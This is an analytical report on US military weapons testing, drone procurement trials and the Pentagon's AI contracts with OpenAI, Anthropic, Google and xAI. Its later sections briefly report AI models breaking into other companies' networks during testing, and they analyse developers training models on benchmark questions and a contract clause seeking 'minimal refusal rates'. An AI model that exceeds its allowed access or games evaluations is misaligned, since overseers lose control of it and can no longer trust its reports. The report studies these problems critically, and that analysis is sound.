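On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website. Amy Henninger, the director, gave the order, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. The reports are now on an internal network, and readers need a Defense Department identity card to open them.

The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons. The worry is reasonable in general, because harmless details can reveal a secret when combined, and AI models are very good at combining them. But it is a weak reason for this step. Any foreign intelligence service that cared about the reports had up to 25 years to download them. On August 17 the files were still on the same public website for anyone who had the addresses,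 as POGO (2026) found before it posted its own copies. The explanation makes more sense for future reports, but a Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public will get those.

The removal may also be illegal. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on sharing, and another statute requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress publicly. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on August 12, asking him to restore the reports and explain the staff cuts, with answers due by August 26. Defense News reported at the end of the month that lawmakers were still demanding answers.

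The office has limited public access to its findings before. For some years after 2001 it kept its annual report off the public website, though reporters could get a printed copy. Tom Christie, who ran the office for most of that time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the reasoning was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He came to favor putting the reports back online. According to Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022), the public version of the 2021 report left out performance data on more than 20 programs because the data was labeled sensitive but not classified. Congress changed the law the next December so that this label no longer excused the office from producing a clean version.

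Congress still receives the reports, so members who vote on a weapon's budget can read what the testers found. Everyone else has lost an easy way to check what a program office or a company claims. The office's final failure count for the minehunting vehicle, for example, comes from one of the reports that can now be opened only with a card reader. It is also harder to tell why a weapon has no public entry. When the office published its reports and followed some 265 programs, a missing entry usually meant that there had been little to test. Now it could also mean that the office stopped monitoring the weapon, or that the findings are bad and available only on the internal network.

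### Rules for testing autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets policy for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unlike the general laws on testing, it is an internal order, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires thorough checks of the hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests to look for unexpected behavior. If the software changes afterwards, testers have to check that the safety features still work. This could be the most demanding rule for a system whose developer updates it every few weeks.

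The directive does not set a minimum number of trials or a pass mark, such as how often a drone may mistake a tractor for a tank. The people who write each test plan decide both. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and from three before the military fields them. The test director is not one of those officials. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need the reviews, but they still need testing.

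The test director judges whether autonomous weapons on the oversight list have been rigorously tested in realistic conditions. The directive also applies to weapons that aren't on the list, but the service that wants the weapon is then largely responsible for deciding whether it meets the requirements. The list has shrunk from 265 programs to 173, and the office doesn't follow about 95 rapid programs. Both of these weaken the directive without changing its text.

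In December 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon's general test policies "do not consistently reflect leading practices", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO found that one of those practices, involving testers early, was largely missing from the policies for major programs and for the middle tier, which together account for most of the Pentagon's weapons spending. Early involvement lets testers find flaws while they are still cheap to fix, and it would bring independent people closer to the tests that release milestone payments. GAO made 13 recommendations, none of which the Pentagon and the services had addressed by August 12, 2026, according to the letter.

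Both chambers of Congress have proposed new rules for autonomous weapons. The House bill would order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, according to a summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The revised directive would have to cover both weapons that act on their own and AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force. It would also have to set requirements for testing, auditable records, and quick retesting after a change.

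The Senate committee's bill would require tests and rules for human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes or fields autonomy in weapons. If the Pentagon sets up a proposed robotics command, its commander would become the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems, according to a digest by PolicyRisk. The commander could also buy limited amounts of prototype and test equipment, up to $20 million per contract. This would give autonomous systems a tester who knows them well, which the shrunken test office may no longer be able to offer. But the same officer would oversee some of the buying and most of the testing, and would have a reason to want the prototypes to do well.

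## Attack drones and autonomy software bought by competitive trial, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon's biggest purchase of small attack drones, the two-year, $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, already puts buying and testing under the same management. The government designs the trials, soldiers fly the drones, and the companies with the best scores get the orders. According to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, administers the program jointly with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges and runs the trials.

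A developer in this program has much less to report than Ford or TRW did, because the buyer sees the hits and misses for itself. But the companies still supply some of the evidence, and officials have their own reasons to want good results. Hegseth had ordered that every Army squad have such drones by the end of fiscal 2026.

The drones are small enough for soldiers to carry. A pilot steers one through its onboard camera and crashes it, with its warhead, into the target. Some have software that takes over for the last part of the attack. (A drone that chose its own targets would also fall under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.)

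### How points become orders

The program uses prototype agreements under section 4022. It announces prices and quantities in advance and pays a fixed price only for drones it receives and accepts, according to SAM Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Phase I* (2025), a copy of the official notice. The companies pay for development and manufacturing. The four main rounds, called Gauntlets, are about six months apart. The original plan was to go from buying 30,000 drones at $5,000 each from 12 companies to buying 150,000 at $2,300 each from five, according to Lopez (2025), *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

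Hundreds of companies applied for the first round, and officials picked 25 based on their written applications. (Some lists have 26, perhaps because one company disappeared from the list of participants in February but later appeared among the winners.) The trial took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Travis Metz, who leads the program, told the Senate that about 100 service members took part and received two hours of training on each drone, according to Breaking Defense's *Drone Dominance* (2026).

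In the long-range task, a soldier flew the drone past waypoints at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 kilometers to a net 10 kilometers away. In the urban task, a soldier had to find and strike a target in a mock town, sometimes one room deep inside a building. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* explains that separate evaluators scored accuracy, setup time and time to find the target, while the soldiers rated how usable each drone was. Officials combined these results and an assessment of each company's production capacity into a score out of 100. Companies could also earn bonus points in a live-warhead test, using their own pilots.

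The soldiers also answered the question "Would you take this drone to battle?" Metz said their answers correlated with every other measure, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. This is only partly reassuring, because a soldier who has just watched a drone miss is unlikely to say yes, so the answers partly reflect the same flights as the other measures.

Eleven companies won orders. Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian drone maker Skyfall, scored 99.3 and could receive an order for up to 2,500 drones. Neros, an American start-up, scored 87.5 and received an order for 2,400. Skycutter's lead of almost 12 points brought it at most 100 more drones, so orders depended on rank and hardly at all on the margin between scores. The largest gap was between eleventh place, which brought an order for 1,500 drones worth up to $7.5 million, and twelfth, which brought no order.

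Scores near the cutoff for winning were very close. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* lists six of the 11 winners between 70 and 73 points, with the four lowest within 0.3 points of one another. Each team used up only 10 drones. If one drone hits its target 70 percent of the time and another hits 60 percent of the time, the worse drone will score more hits in 10 attempts each about 24 percent of the time and tie about 17 percent of the time. Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between pilots had added noise. Luck probably decided whether some of the lowest-scoring winners and some of the losers received orders.

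### What changed in the second round

Officials used a flight qualifier to choose entrants for the second round. In June 2026, 49 companies brought 79 systems to Camp Grayling, Michigan, each with 20 drones to use up at its own expense. The official rules, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), split the competition into long-range strikes of up to 20 kilometers and close-quarters attacks within 2 kilometers. Company pilots flew the drones, and about 10 companies in each category were to advance to the second round.

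Each of those companies then received a paid order for 120 drones, due two weeks before the main trial. A company that missed the deadline lost its place and its payment. Soldiers trained on some of the 120 drones and flew the rest in the trial, so a company could not win with a few hand-built samples. It could still build 150 and send the best 120, but that is much weaker selection than picking the best five.

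| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Entrants | 25 companies, chosen on paper | 19 companies with 23 drone designs, after a flying qualifier |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Soldiers' training | 2 hours | About 3 days |
| Jamming | Not part of the test | Part of the planned scenarios |
| Official long-range result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 designs reached 15 km |
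| Winners | 11 companies | 9 companies (Neros won in both categories) |
| Drones the Pentagon planned to buy | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes a social media post in which the Defense Innovation Unit compared the two long-range results. Some of the enormous apparent improvement over six months is surely real, because the second round was meant to include jamming as well as longer distances, but the comparison is unfair to the first round.

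The main reason is the qualifier, whose rules called for officials to dismiss any long-range drone that couldn't fly 10 kilometers, so the weak designs should have been gone before the second round began. It would be fairer to compare the 24 percent with the share of long-range systems that reached 10 kilometers at Camp Grayling. The second-round drones were also built for distance, whereas in the first round one drone had to do both tasks. And the pine trees at Fort Benning weakened radio signals, which Metz called an unintended but useful source of difficulty.

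The two figures may count different things. Twenty-four percent is exactly six out of 25, so it could be the share of designs that ever reached 10 kilometers or the share of flights that did. The second figure counts designs, and a design may need only one good flight to have "made it" to 15 kilometers. Suppose each of the 11 designs got that far on only one flight in five and had 20 attempts. The chance that all 11 would succeed at least once is (1 − 0.8²⁰)¹¹, or about 88 percent. The buyer, not a developer, published the flattering second figure. The post is true, but a soldier can learn little from it about whether the next drone will arrive.

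### What the scores left out

The first round did not test drones against jamming or other countermeasures, although jamming is one of the main ways to stop them in Ukraine. The long-range target stood still. Sources disagree on whether the drones flew at night. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that they were not tested at night, while Zoldi's account of Metz's remarks includes urban missions by day and night. The War Department later said that the second round would expand into night operations, which fits the Inside Unmanned Systems report better.

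Leaving out jamming probably did not help the top scorer, Skycutter, because its drone trails a fiber-optic cable and a jammer can't cut its link to the pilot. It more likely helped radio-controlled drones lower on the list. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes program officials describing the ranking as a "snapshot" of how the invited companies did in these missions, not a statement about the best drones in the industry.

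The first round's results quickly went out of date. Only Skycutter, Neros and ModalAI won orders in both rounds under their own names. Perennial Autonomy, which had taken the place of the first round's third-ranked company, came first at long range in the second. Four earlier winners, Auterion, Ukrainian Defense Drones, Griffon and Ascent, flew in the second round and won nothing. XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense won orders in the second round after missing out in the first.

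Jamming, better drones, the split into two categories, longer training or luck may explain these changes. Because all of them changed at once, it's impossible to tell from the rankings which mattered. Officials could have learned more by flying a few unchanged first-round drones in the second round as a baseline. This would have cost little, since the Pentagon had already ordered thousands of them.

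### Building a drone for the test

In December 2025 the Pentagon told companies that the first round's tasks would probably be a 10-kilometer strike over open ground and a 1-kilometer strike in a mock town, both with a dummy payload of at least 2 kilograms, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’* (2025). The trial began about 11 weeks later, which is enough time to choose a battery, an antenna and a propeller for a known distance and weight. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that Swarm Defense built prototypes in under three weeks for the Pentagon's later competition for reusable bomber drones.

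Tuning a drone to the task does no harm if the task closely matches the job. A company that adds range because the Pentagon tests range has done what the Pentagon wanted. Skycutter's co-founder said that many competitors had brought overengineered designs, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Publishing a simple task may have discouraged some of that. Tuning does harm when the task doesn't measure qualities that matter. A fiber-optic cable can snag on obstacles and keeps a drone from circling back for another attack, but a short test against a fixed target won't penalize either fault much. A two-week trial also doesn't show whether a drone still works after a year in storage.

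The second round's rules made it harder to tune a drone to the test. Companies did not know the full scenarios beforehand and were told not to expect contact with the soldiers during them. Officials published the ranking but kept the scoring method secret and gave losers no debriefing. The secrecy makes it difficult to design a drone around the scoring formula, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking that formula. Fifth place at long range earned an order for at least 4,000 drones at $4,500 each, or $18 million. A company that came sixth got nothing and could not find out whether it had lost on accuracy, on the soldiers' opinions or on its supply chain.

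A company could also ask for time in a "demo lane" to show abilities that the standard tests missed, and officials could take this into account in the overall evaluation. This is a sensible way to notice good ideas that the test designers did not expect. However, it is the only flying in the main trial where the company chooses what to show, and because the scoring method is secret, it is impossible to tell how much a good demonstration counted.

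Companies still reported on their own parts and factories. They had to submit a list of components and sign a statement that their application was accurate and complete, and the Pentagon reserved the right to contact suppliers and visit factories. First-round deliveries are a rough test of the production ratings. Neros, which officials had rated highly, finished its order first, and Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon had also finished by late August. Ascent, which officials had rated the most production-ready, had not. High ratings therefore didn't reliably predict which companies would deliver soonest, though Ascent's delay doesn't show that it exaggerated, because a shortage of permitted parts held up most of the industry.

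### Late drones, and drones awaiting inspection

In the War Department's June 2026 announcement, Metz said the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 drones. Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reports that the program's own website showed 20,000 at about that time. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that by August 25, more than five months after the results, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 percent. Metz may have been counting orders he expected to place soon. But anyone could check his figure against the website, which is an advantage over the Sergeant York program, whose data sheet for Congress left out how little the gun had been driven.

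The agreements set a deadline for each half of an order and let the Pentagon pay less for late drones or cancel them. In the second round, half the drones are due within two and a half months and the rest within five. The Pentagon pays 20 percent less for drones and munitions that arrive between the fifth and eighth months, and after that it can cancel whatever is missing. First place at long range is worth $36 million in drones and about $15.6 million in munitions, so a company that delivered the second half of that order two months late would lose roughly $5 million. Late delivery can also count against a company in later rounds. Neros finished early, in July, and received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

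Because these terms reward a company for shipping on time, inspecting the delivered drones becomes more important. Under the first-round notice, the Pentagon would pay only for acceptable drones, and it had not accepted everything it received. In late August the website marked all the drones from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as "pending inspection". Inside Unmanned Systems wrote that this could mean a problem with their components or slow paperwork.

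It is less clear whether anyone checks that the delivered drones fly as well as the ones that won. The second round's rules let the Pentagon reject a batch and withhold payment if the parts come from forbidden countries, but they describe no flight test of delivered batches. They also allow for design changes after the trial, since they require a company to update its training materials if it makes any. A manufacturer that can't get the motor it used in August and faces a 20 percent penalty in February has good reason to try another. The new motor may be just as good, but only the manufacturer would have flight data to show it.

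Testing a random sample would be a cheap way to check. Suppose 10 percent of the drones in a batch can't fly properly. Soldiers who flew 22 drones chosen at random would have about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding at least one faulty drone. Those 22 drones would cost about $99,000, or around half a percent of an $18 million order. Detecting a modest fall in accuracy would take more flights, but soldiers have to practice with these drones anyway, and the Pentagon could score some of those flights.

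### Germany's orders from Helsing and Stark

Germany has also bought attack drones after trials with soldiers, though it has published much less about the results. In the autumn of 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Virtus, an attack drone from the German start-up Stark, had missed its target on all four attempts in exercises with British and German forces. The HX-2, from Stark's larger rival Helsing, reportedly did better. Stark replied that it often crashed its drones as part of developing them.

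Four attempts is a small sample, but missing all four is still evidence of a low hit rate. A drone that hits half the time would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, and one that hits 70 percent of the time, less than 1 percent. The version of the Virtus that flew that autumn was therefore probably not a good drone. If the misses had a cause that Stark could fix, they are weaker evidence about the Virtus a few months later.

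In February 2026 the budget committee of the German parliament approved first orders from Stark and Helsing, worth roughly €270 million each. The contracts allow for much larger orders later, which the committee limited and wanted to review. Stark won its contract despite its failed trials, apparently on equal terms with Helsing. The ministry may have had evidence that Stark had solved the problem. It also wanted more than one supplier, which gave it a reason to overlook a bad trial. Repeating the autumn exercise with the current Virtus, and publishing the number of hits and attempts, would help to show which explanation is right.

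The German forces have to qualify a new munition before ordinary units can fire it, so a failure at that stage could delay deliveries. But qualification mainly protects the first order, and most of the possible money is in later orders, which depend on a parliamentary vote that doesn't itself test the weapon. Those orders will depend on performance, much as they do in the American program, if the ministry gives the committee hit rates from trials that its own soldiers flew and scored. If lawmakers get only a delivery schedule and a favorable price, they will be in the same position as the American officials who had to decide on the Sergeant York's production options.

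### Six software suppliers for the Air Force's drone wingmen

The US Air Force is buying larger drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. In June 2026 it gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first of them, and six other companies are competing to develop the software that will fly them, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). The Air Force owns the standard that connects software to aircraft, so that it can run one company's software on another's drone and replace the software later.

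This allows a fairer contest than the Gauntlet. When a small attack drone misses, the cause may be the motor, the radio, the software or the soldier. If six programs fly the same aircraft through the same scenarios, most of the difference between them comes from the software. The Air Force can also repeat a simulated mission thousands of times at little cost, which removes most of the luck. For the contest to be fair, it has to run the simulations itself and keep some scenarios secret, because otherwise a company could practice them until its software passes.

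Buying the aircraft and the software separately also creates a new kind of dispute. After a bad flight, each company can blame the other's product and will want the flight left out of its own score. The Air Force will need complete flight logs that it can read without either company's help, and it will need to write a rule for assigning blame before the first flight.

### Anduril's reply to reports of its failures

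In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported several failures at Anduril, a company founded in 2017 that makes drones, interceptors and the software that links them. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running its software stopped working, and sailors warned that the problems could lead to deaths. A ground test damaged the engine of Fury, the aircraft Anduril was developing for the Air Force. In August a test of its Anvil interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using its Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

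Anduril answered that failures like these are normal in weapons development, that it tests hard in order to find them, and that they do not indicate fundamental flaws in its technology. Other developers, including Stark, make the same case and add that companies will run easier tests if buyers and reporters punish every failure.

That last claim is right when the company chooses the test that determines its pay. Suppose a milestone payment is $1 million, and the company's drone would pass an easy test 90 percent of the time and a hard one 50 percent of the time. Choosing the hard test lowers the company's expected payment by (0.9 − 0.5) × $1 million = $400,000. Unless the company expects to gain more than that from the faults the hard test would reveal, it will choose the easy one, and the buyer will learn less.

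The argument is much weaker when the buyer sets the test. A company in the Gauntlet can't choose an easier course, so it can only prepare. Hard private tests are the best preparation, because a crash on the company's own range loses it one drone, while a fault that appears at Fort Carson can lose it an $18 million order. Paying for success in the buyer's trial therefore encourages the hard testing that developers say they want. It also helps that a company can fail a scored trial and recover. The best evidence of this in these programs is that XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense all won orders after failing a first round.

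The Pentagon could go further by letting companies fail in realistic tests that aren't scored. In the second round's rules, it promises a lasting test site for the third round, where companies can try changes within weeks against GPS jamming and other countermeasures they can't easily reproduce. According to *Drone Dominance*, a page from NSTXL, the consortium that handles the program's applications, new entrants to the third round start with a slide presentation and a live flight evaluation. The slides reintroduce some self-reporting, but officials can use the flight to check it.

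Anduril's argument also fits some of its failures better than others. Engineers run an engine on the ground so that any failure happens there, and the damage to Fury cost money but put no pilot or customer at risk. The fire in Oregon also happened in a test, though neighbors of a test range might reasonably ask for better precautions. The Navy exercise is harder to defend this way, because sailors were working around the boats and thought them dangerous. The Altius failures are also harder to defend, because Ukrainian soldiers were using the drones in combat rather than testing them, and a drone that misses at the front may give away the position of the people who launched it.

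When a company waits until a newspaper has found its failures and then defends them by saying "we fail often," buyers still don't know which product failed, how often, or whether the company has fixed the cause. A developer that believes failures are useful could give its customers a complete list of its test flights, including the aborted ones, and ask them to judge it on the trend. In return, buyers would have to promise not to cancel an order over an early crash. Without such a list, outsiders see the company's videos of successful flights and a few leaked failures, neither of which is a fair sample.

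In a smaller case from 2026, a company's account of a trial differed from that of the people who took part. Anduril supplies the data layer for the Army's new command network, which more than 8,500 soldiers tried out in a 10-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. The company said its Bolt-M drone was connected to the network. DefenseScoop's *how soldiers wrestled with drones in the mojave desert* (2026) reports that none of the soldiers it interviewed there said the drones they tested were on it. Both accounts could be true, since the soldiers may have flown other drones or not known what theirs were connected to. The Army could check which drones were on the network, and for how long, from its connection logs, if it can read them without asking Anduril.

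## The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

The Pentagon now buys software that summarizes intelligence reports. Connection logs can show whether a drone was on a network, but not whether a summary is correct. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These products run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and write code. Companies also set them up as "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows."

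The terms stayed mostly secret until September 2026, when The Intercept, a news site that had sued for the records, reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The government blacked out large parts of many documents, so some important terms may still be hidden.

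### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million commitment

Each agreement is worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon has not committed to spending that much. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's record of the OpenAI agreement, reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, which describes a "fixed amount" agreement with $1,999,998 committed at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling. At the end of March 2026, more than nine months later, the record showed an increase of one dollar. Such databases can lag and may omit classified work, so OpenAI may have received more.

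The Intercept's account mentions no clause that ties payment to a measured test score, such as answering 90 percent of a set of logistics questions correctly, though the blacked-out passages could contain one. Under the public text, the Pentagon pays the companies for delivering work, and the main reward for good performance is the chance of a larger order.

The agreements have a considerable chance of leading to larger awards. HigherGov lists the OpenAI award as competed, which is one of the legal conditions for a follow-on production order without new competition. The Mack Institute, a research center at the Wharton School, also saw the involvement of the largest AI developers as a sign that awards could be large in the long term.

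Suppose a frank briefing about a model's mistakes lowers a company's chance of receiving the remaining $198 million by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.1 × $198 million = $19.8 million, about ten times what the Pentagon committed to OpenAI at signing. The prospect of later money could therefore give a company a reason to play down mistakes in its reports, even if no current payment depended on them.

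The military expanded its use of the models before the prototype work was finished. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that let the armed forces use its models on classified networks, although its prototype agreement now runs until June 2027. Unlike a follow-on production order, an amendment doesn't require a finding that the prototype project was completed successfully. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

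Officials have said little about how they compare the models, and most of it concerns users' opinions. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that users of the Maven Smart System, a military targeting and intelligence tool, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Soldiers' opinions are useful and hard for a company to fake. But users can judge speed and convenience immediately, while they may never learn that a fluent answer was wrong, so a company that competes for their approval has more reason to work on the qualities they notice.

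### What the companies tell the Pentagon

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The companies brief officials on how their models perform, present case studies and give feedback on the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy. They also forecast the risks of future models and join "tabletop exercises", in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Later versions of OpenAI's contract add testing of "mission models", which are model versions for national security work.

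All of this is useful to a buyer, and nearly all of it could give a misleading picture without containing a false statement.

| What the company provides | How it could mislead | What would help the Pentagon check it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings on model performance | The company picks the tests and the version of the model | The right to rerun the tests on the version the military uses |
| Case studies of applications | The company presents the ones that worked | A list of every application it tried |
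| Risk forecasts | Dramatic future dangers crowd out dull present errors | A comparison of earlier forecasts with what happened |
| Advice on AI strategy | The seller recommends more of what it sells | A second opinion from someone with nothing to sell |
| Testing and refinement of mission models (OpenAI) | The company tunes the model to the test questions | Questions the company has never seen |

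The last of these problems could arise from the information-sharing provision, because the Pentagon also gives information to the companies. That information may include "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", which are collections of test questions or tasks that represent military work. Developers need realistic examples to build something useful, but if they train a model on the same questions that officials later use to grade it, its score will rise by more than the model has improved. To prevent this, the Pentagon could share half of each collection and withhold the other half for grading. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, has taken a similar approach. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's new platform uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

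Once a model runs on a classified network, its developer may not see what people ask it or how it answers, and in that respect the developer knows less than Ford or TRW did. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A complete report on how a model behaves in military use would therefore have to include the Pentagon's records.

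OpenAI's February amendment partly closes this gap by placing company engineers with military commands to help people use the system. The engineers will see failures that nobody at headquarters would hear about. They will also be present when a user decides whether a bad answer was caused by the model or by a badly worded request. Decisions of this kind shaped the minehunter's score. The law largely keeps contractor staff out of operational tests of major weapons.

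No public evidence shows that any of the four companies gave the Pentagon a distorted report under these agreements. That absence is only weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because the briefings are secret and nobody has published independent measurements to compare them with. The Navy's minehunting figures also seemed accurate until another office scored the same trials.

### Asking developers to forecast their own risks

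According to the contracts, the Pentagon wants risk forecasts from the companies because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the military avoid "strategic surprise" from the next generation of models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this claim is dubious. She considers it a conflict of interest to let companies report the risks of their own products, and a "subversion of democratic processes" to let them settle questions with life-or-death consequences. She says their forecasts have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She wants independent assessments instead.

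She makes a good point about which risks the companies choose. Warning that next year's model could be dangerously powerful also helps advertise it, unlike reporting that this year's model misreads one supply table in 50. If officials reward interesting forecasts, they may get many such warnings and few reports of current errors, even from sincere people.

The case for still listening to developers is that they have the training data, the results of internal tests and early access to models that no outsider has tried. Without this information, an independent tester may spend months finding a weakness that the company's engineers could have quickly described.

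Khlaaf also questioned whether the companies were fit to help build safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. The break-ins were a serious failure of control. People know about them because the companies disclosed them, which is evidence that the companies sometimes report very embarrassing behavior, though it doesn't show how much they leave out.

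The Pentagon can use both the developers' knowledge and independent measurement by asking a company where its model is likely to fail and having someone else measure how often it does. The company would then lose little by naming a weakness that the tester would probably have found anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not accept the output of AI on "institutional faith" alone.

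### The clause about refusals

Commercial language models refuse some requests for safety reasons. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military planner with lawful orders could not use the product for that part of the job.

One of the released documents, a version of the OpenAI agreement numbered P00003, addresses this problem. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver, and defines mission models as ones designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify how low the rate should be or which requests it covers.

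OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans, who said the document appeared to be a draft the Pentagon had proposed, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

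There are reasons to doubt that the version with the clause was just a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Both sides also signed a separate document on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and eventually wrote that it was not the final version.

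None of this disproves the denials. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and two versions of an amendment could easily carry the same number. The Pentagon's statement covers only "active" contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier contract had contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial is not limited in that way. Publishing the correct P00003 would settle the matter. The Pentagon had promised to provide it but had given no date when The Intercept's article appeared. The February 27 contract has the same heading about testing mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

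Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals. Khlaaf thinks this probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could also have meant a model that stops refusing reasonable military requests and still refuses others. A refusal rate alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose testers give each of three models 1,000 requests, of which 950 are proper and 50 should be declined, such as a request to build files on American citizens without legal authority.

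| Model | Proper requests refused | Improper requests answered | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial version | 95 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 14% |
| Version that judges requests better | 19 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 6.4% |
| Version without safeguards | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 0% |

A buyer who wants the lowest refusal rate would choose the version without safeguards. The column on improper requests shows what is wrong with that version, but it exists only if the test includes such requests. A contract that requires reporting only on refusals gives the developer no reason to include them. If the test contains only the 950 proper requests, the report would correctly give the three rates as 10, 2 and 0 percent, and the version without safeguards would look like a clear improvement.

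A target for refusals could also change how a model responds when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an analyst asks whether a truck in a blurry image is carrying civilians, and the model answers that it can't tell. A strict scorer might count that as a refusal. A developer under pressure to lower the refusal rate could train the model to guess, which would make its answers wrong more often. To catch this, the Pentagon would have to measure the accuracy of answers and count "I can't tell" as correct when the evidence is missing.

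The target would also make some good results look like failures. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its public statement on the February agreement, OpenAI rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and says it is unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance. If its engineers found that a mission model declined 90 percent of requests for mass surveillance, that would be evidence that the safeguards worked. But under a contract that called for minimal refusals, the same result would also count against the product, and the engineers might prefer to leave such requests out of the tests they report.

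### The terms Anthropic refused

When OpenAI announced its agreement in 2025, it said that every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. By January 2026, the Pentagon planned to add language to its contracts permitting "any lawful use" of an AI system. According to LexBlog, this policy means that companies' usage rules should add no limits beyond the law's. Secretary Hegseth said that month, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

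Anthropic would not sign an amendment for classified networks unless it prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned government use of its services. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, but Michael said in September that a second designation still stood while another court considered it. He also said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies.

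In its lawsuit, Anthropic explains its position partly by saying that Claude can't yet do such work safely or reliably. It told the Pentagon that its product wasn't good enough for something the Pentagon might want to do, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Other developers may conclude that being frank about a model's limits can lose them business.

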